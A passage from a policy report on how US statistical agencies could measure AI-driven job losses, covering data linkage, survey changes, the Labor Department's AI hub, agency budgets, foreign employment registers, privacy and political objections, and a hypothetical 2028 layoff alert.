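The Census Bureau holds both the main surveys of firms' AI use and the linked wage records, but does not routinely connect them. Chequer and colleagues matched one of the surveys to tax forms, so the obstacle is probably staff time and priorities more than law. A routine link would provide data on employment, hires and separations at AI-using firms, by industry and region.

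The surveys also need improvement. The Annual Business Survey's questions have changed between years. Its 2023 edition included a question on whether technology had changed the number of workers, but did not separate AI from other automation. Goldschlag recommends including AI questions in the annual survey every year, running more frequent AI supplements to the fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and adding AI questions to the official turnover survey. The last change would give regular counts of hires and layoffs at firms that use AI.

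Employers do not always know which AI tools their staff use. ITIF's *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data* notes that people draft and summarise with public chatbots before their company has bought any AI tools, and recommends surveying workers as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025) proposes adding an AI supplement to the monthly household survey, with questions about entry-level work and training. AI companies could also share standardised usage data and let statistical agencies match their business customers to official records. This would measure how heavily each firm uses AI, whereas the fortnightly survey's yes-or-no question records only whether it does.

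Exposure scores would also need more recent data. Beech notes that O*NET, the task database behind most of these scores, averages 71 observations per occupation and includes some data from 2006.

None of these links would establish why a particular employer cut jobs. To find out, officials would have to investigate a random sample of layoffs, with the power to see software contracts and records of AI use. The sample should come from clusters of benefit claims as well as layoff notices, because many layoffs fall below the notice thresholds. If AI were the main cause of 10% of layoffs, officials could estimate that share to within about three percentage points by sampling 400 layoffs a year. At 40 hours each, the investigations would require about eight full-time staff.

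### What the US government has promised and can staff

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Labor Department to create a research hub on AI and work. In April 2026 an official said it would open in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have committed to sharing data and insights, including Indeed, Lightcast, LinkedIn, OpenAI, and the workplace software companies UKG and Workday. The list does not include ADP or Anthropic, whose data much of the existing research relies on. The page describes the hub's plans but presents no results.

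Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, said the department formed these partnerships because "the government does not have the data". He told Axios in August that the department had signed memorandums with many technology companies and would publish the findings (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026).

The agreements are voluntary, and The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that firms with the most sensitive job changes may decline to take part. Suppose 100 companies of equal size could share data, and AI has led 20 of them to cut staff by 10%, an average cut of 2% across all 100. If half of those 20 stay out, the department would report an average cut of 1.1% among the remaining 90, little more than half the true figure. Several partners also sell AI. Voluntary data could still show how companies use AI, but they are a poor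 basis for estimating displacement.

Congress has asked for more. It attached a directive to the 2026 budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including job loss, and nine senators followed up with a letter that spring, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Several bills would go further:

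- The Workforce Transparency Act would have the Labor Department collect and publish information that employers volunteer.
- The AWARE Act, which a House committee has approved, would make the Bureau compile statistics on AI adoption, as Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection* reports.
- The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would start with public comments and an expert workshop within 180 days of enactment, so its data would come later still.

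The agencies would have to do this work with fewer people. The 2025 budget gave the Bureau of Labor Statistics $704 million and the equivalent of 2,019 full-time staff. For 2026, the White House asked for $648 million and Congress provided $708.5 million, but staffing still fell to 1,773. For 2027, the bureau requested $40.5 million less, including $21.1 million in savings from attrition and reorganisation. It would save another $14.5 million by suspending a new group of participants in its long-running surveys of people's working lives. Its supporters want at least $754 million, according to their letter (Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

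The Labor Department as a whole faces larger cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026) puts the request at $9.9 billion, a 26% reduction, and PLANADVISER reports that staff would fall from 12,988 to 10,740. The American Statistical Association says the main exception to the proposed cuts in statistical budgets is the Census Bureau's preparation for the 2030 census. That money would not pay for linking AI surveys to wage records. The administration also wants to move the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Commerce Department, which contains the Census Bureau. A merger might eventually make linkage easier, but reorganising two understaffed agencies could delay it.

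The Bureau of Labor Statistics is moving its state-level figures on job openings, hires and separations from monthly to annual publication, Newsroom America reported in September 2026. The Census Bureau has offered states a framework that uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators instead. These cover far more employers but arrive months later.

### What other governments have

Other countries hold faster and more detailed employment records, but these were not designed to detect AI's effects, and few governments have announced plans to use them for that purpose.

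| Place | In operation | Missing or only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Pay reports every payday, with a first employment estimate two weeks after the month | No occupation; the government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 |
| Denmark | Monthly register with occupation and hours, and an official survey of firms' AI use | Results linking the two come from research papers, not a regular series |
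| Norway | Monthly employer reports with occupation and hours | The employer reports do not measure AI use |
| Sweden | Monthly pay reports | Occupation is in a slower register |
| Australia | Payday reports that give the reason a job ended | No occupation |
| Canada | An employer record whenever a worker's earnings stop, with hours and a reason | No code for AI; the 2025 budget promised C$25 million over six years to measure AI and technology |
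| European Union | A yearly survey of firms' AI use, and notices to national authorities of collective redundancies | No employment register covering all member states |

Denmark is closest to the system described here and could add a regular publication without collecting new data. Canada's employer record deserves more attention from American states. Employers must file it whether or not the worker applies for benefits, so it avoids the low filing rates that weaken American claims data. Beech notes that some American employers discourage claims because claims can raise their taxes.

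Good administrative records also give a government employment data when surveys fail. Britain's statistics office temporarily stopped publishing unemployment estimates from its household survey because too few people responded, according to EIG's *US Statistical Agencies Deserve Support*. Payroll reports still showed how many people had jobs, but they could not replace the unemployment estimates because they do not show who is looking for work.

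### Objections to building it

Linking someone's pay, benefits, occupation and employer creates a file that could harm people if it leaked or if another agency used it to investigate them. The new-hire directory is a particular worry because the government built it for child support enforcement, not statistics. The best protection is to match the records inside the Census Bureau, which by law can use the data only for statistics, then remove names and Social Security numbers and publish only totals. But if one insurer employs most of a county's claims clerks, the Bureau must suppress the county's figure to protect the company, even though displacement may be easiest to see there.

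Employers would also have to report more. Large companies usually have job titles and hours in their payroll software, but a restaurant owner may not know the federal code for a line cook. States could ask for a plain job title and assign the code themselves, as ADP's researchers do. The Danish central bank's results suggest that small employers are the ones to watch, so giving them free software and an extra year to comply would be better than exempting them.

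Cost is a weaker objection. The Bureau's supporters want $754 million, which is $45.5 million more than it received for 2026, and the extra money would pay for much besides AI. Eight investigators would cost a tiny fraction of that increase. Modernising state benefit computers would cost far more, but states need to do that anyway to pay people on time.

Political pressure is harder to guard against. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 after accusing her, without evidence, of rigging the figures. A survey cited by The Spokesman-Review found that the share of Americans who trust federal data fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a Bureau economist, as commissioner in August 2026. An administration that has promoted AI could have reasons to play down job losses, and its opponents could have reasons to exaggerate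 them.

A government can limit this by fixing the formula and release dates in advance, publishing the code, and giving an outside body its own access to the data. California's tracker has some of this protection because a university institute produces it with the state agency. No rule will stop a determined government from withdrawing data, but independent copies make withdrawal easier to notice.

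The remaining danger is that a published number leads to policy based on weak evidence. In the payroll findings in Chandar's slides, controlling for other causes cut the gap in young workers' employment growth by about half, so a law that tied spending to the raw gap would cost far more than one that tied it to the adjusted gap.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This is persuasive for help that people need regardless of why they lost their job. A clerk laid off after a merger needs job-search advice and an income just as much as one laid off because of automation. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how past American programmes often tied help to a cause, such as imports or environmental rules affecting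 coal miners and loggers. Under such programmes, officials have to establish the cause before they can pay anyone.

The cause of job losses matters more for expensive, long-term decisions. If insurers have permanently automated claims handling, the state should retrain clerks for other work, but if they are cutting back after a bad year, some of those jobs will return. A sensible system would therefore require stronger evidence of the cause for more expensive responses.

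### An alert in 2028

In a hypothetical example, a state has the whole system running, and workers from high-exposure jobs at one region's insurers normally file 1,000 benefit claims a month, with a standard deviation of 180. The state chose this group in advance for a cumulative test with an alarm threshold of 3. From 1 February 2028, these insurers lay off about 600 people a month, in groups too small to require notices.

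| Date | New evidence | Running total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 1,150 claims in February | 0.3 | None |
| 15 April | 1,290 claims in March | 1.4 | None |
| 15 May | 1,340 claims in April | 2.8 | Analysts check postings for claims staff, which are down 25% |
| 15 June | 1,350 claims in May | 4.2 (alarm) | Job-search help, more benefit staff, and investigation of 30 layoffs |
| Early July | New-hire reports show insurers recruiting 20% fewer people under 25 in May | | Colleges prepare short courses |
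| Late July | Payroll files for May show the fall is mainly in claims handling | | Retraining places and a temporary benefit extension |
| 15 September | Investigators find that AI took over the work in 18 of the 30 layoffs | | Two-year retraining fund |
| December | Wage records for April to June | | Continue, change or end the programme |

By the time the alarm goes off, the insurers have laid off about 2,700 people. The first response is cheap and would be useful even if AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. State Rapid Response teams already do this work.

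The state cannot wait for the wage records before extending benefits. People who lost their jobs on 1 February reach the end of 26 weeks of benefits around 1 August, at least three months before those records are usable. In a state that pays for only 12 weeks, their benefits would end in late April, before the alarm. The federal and state programme for extending benefits would not help, because it depends on statewide unemployment, which 2,700 layoffs would barely change. The legislature would need to authorise the money beforehand, with an end date in case the alarm proved false.

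The investigations provide the first direct evidence on cause. With only 30 cases, the finding of 60% could easily be off by 18 percentage points, but even 42% would mean AI caused a large share of the layoffs. That justifies retraining clerks for other occupations. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring a retraining programme that could grow with the scale of the disruption.

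In December the wage records show how many of the 1,200 people laid off in February and March had been paid by another employer by June. If 500 had, and the insurers that reported using AI accounted for most of the fall in employment, the state would keep the fund open and contact the other 700, some of whom may never have claimed benefits. If insurers without AI had cut just as many clerks, the state should keep helping those already enrolled but start no new long courses until investigators had examined more layoffs.
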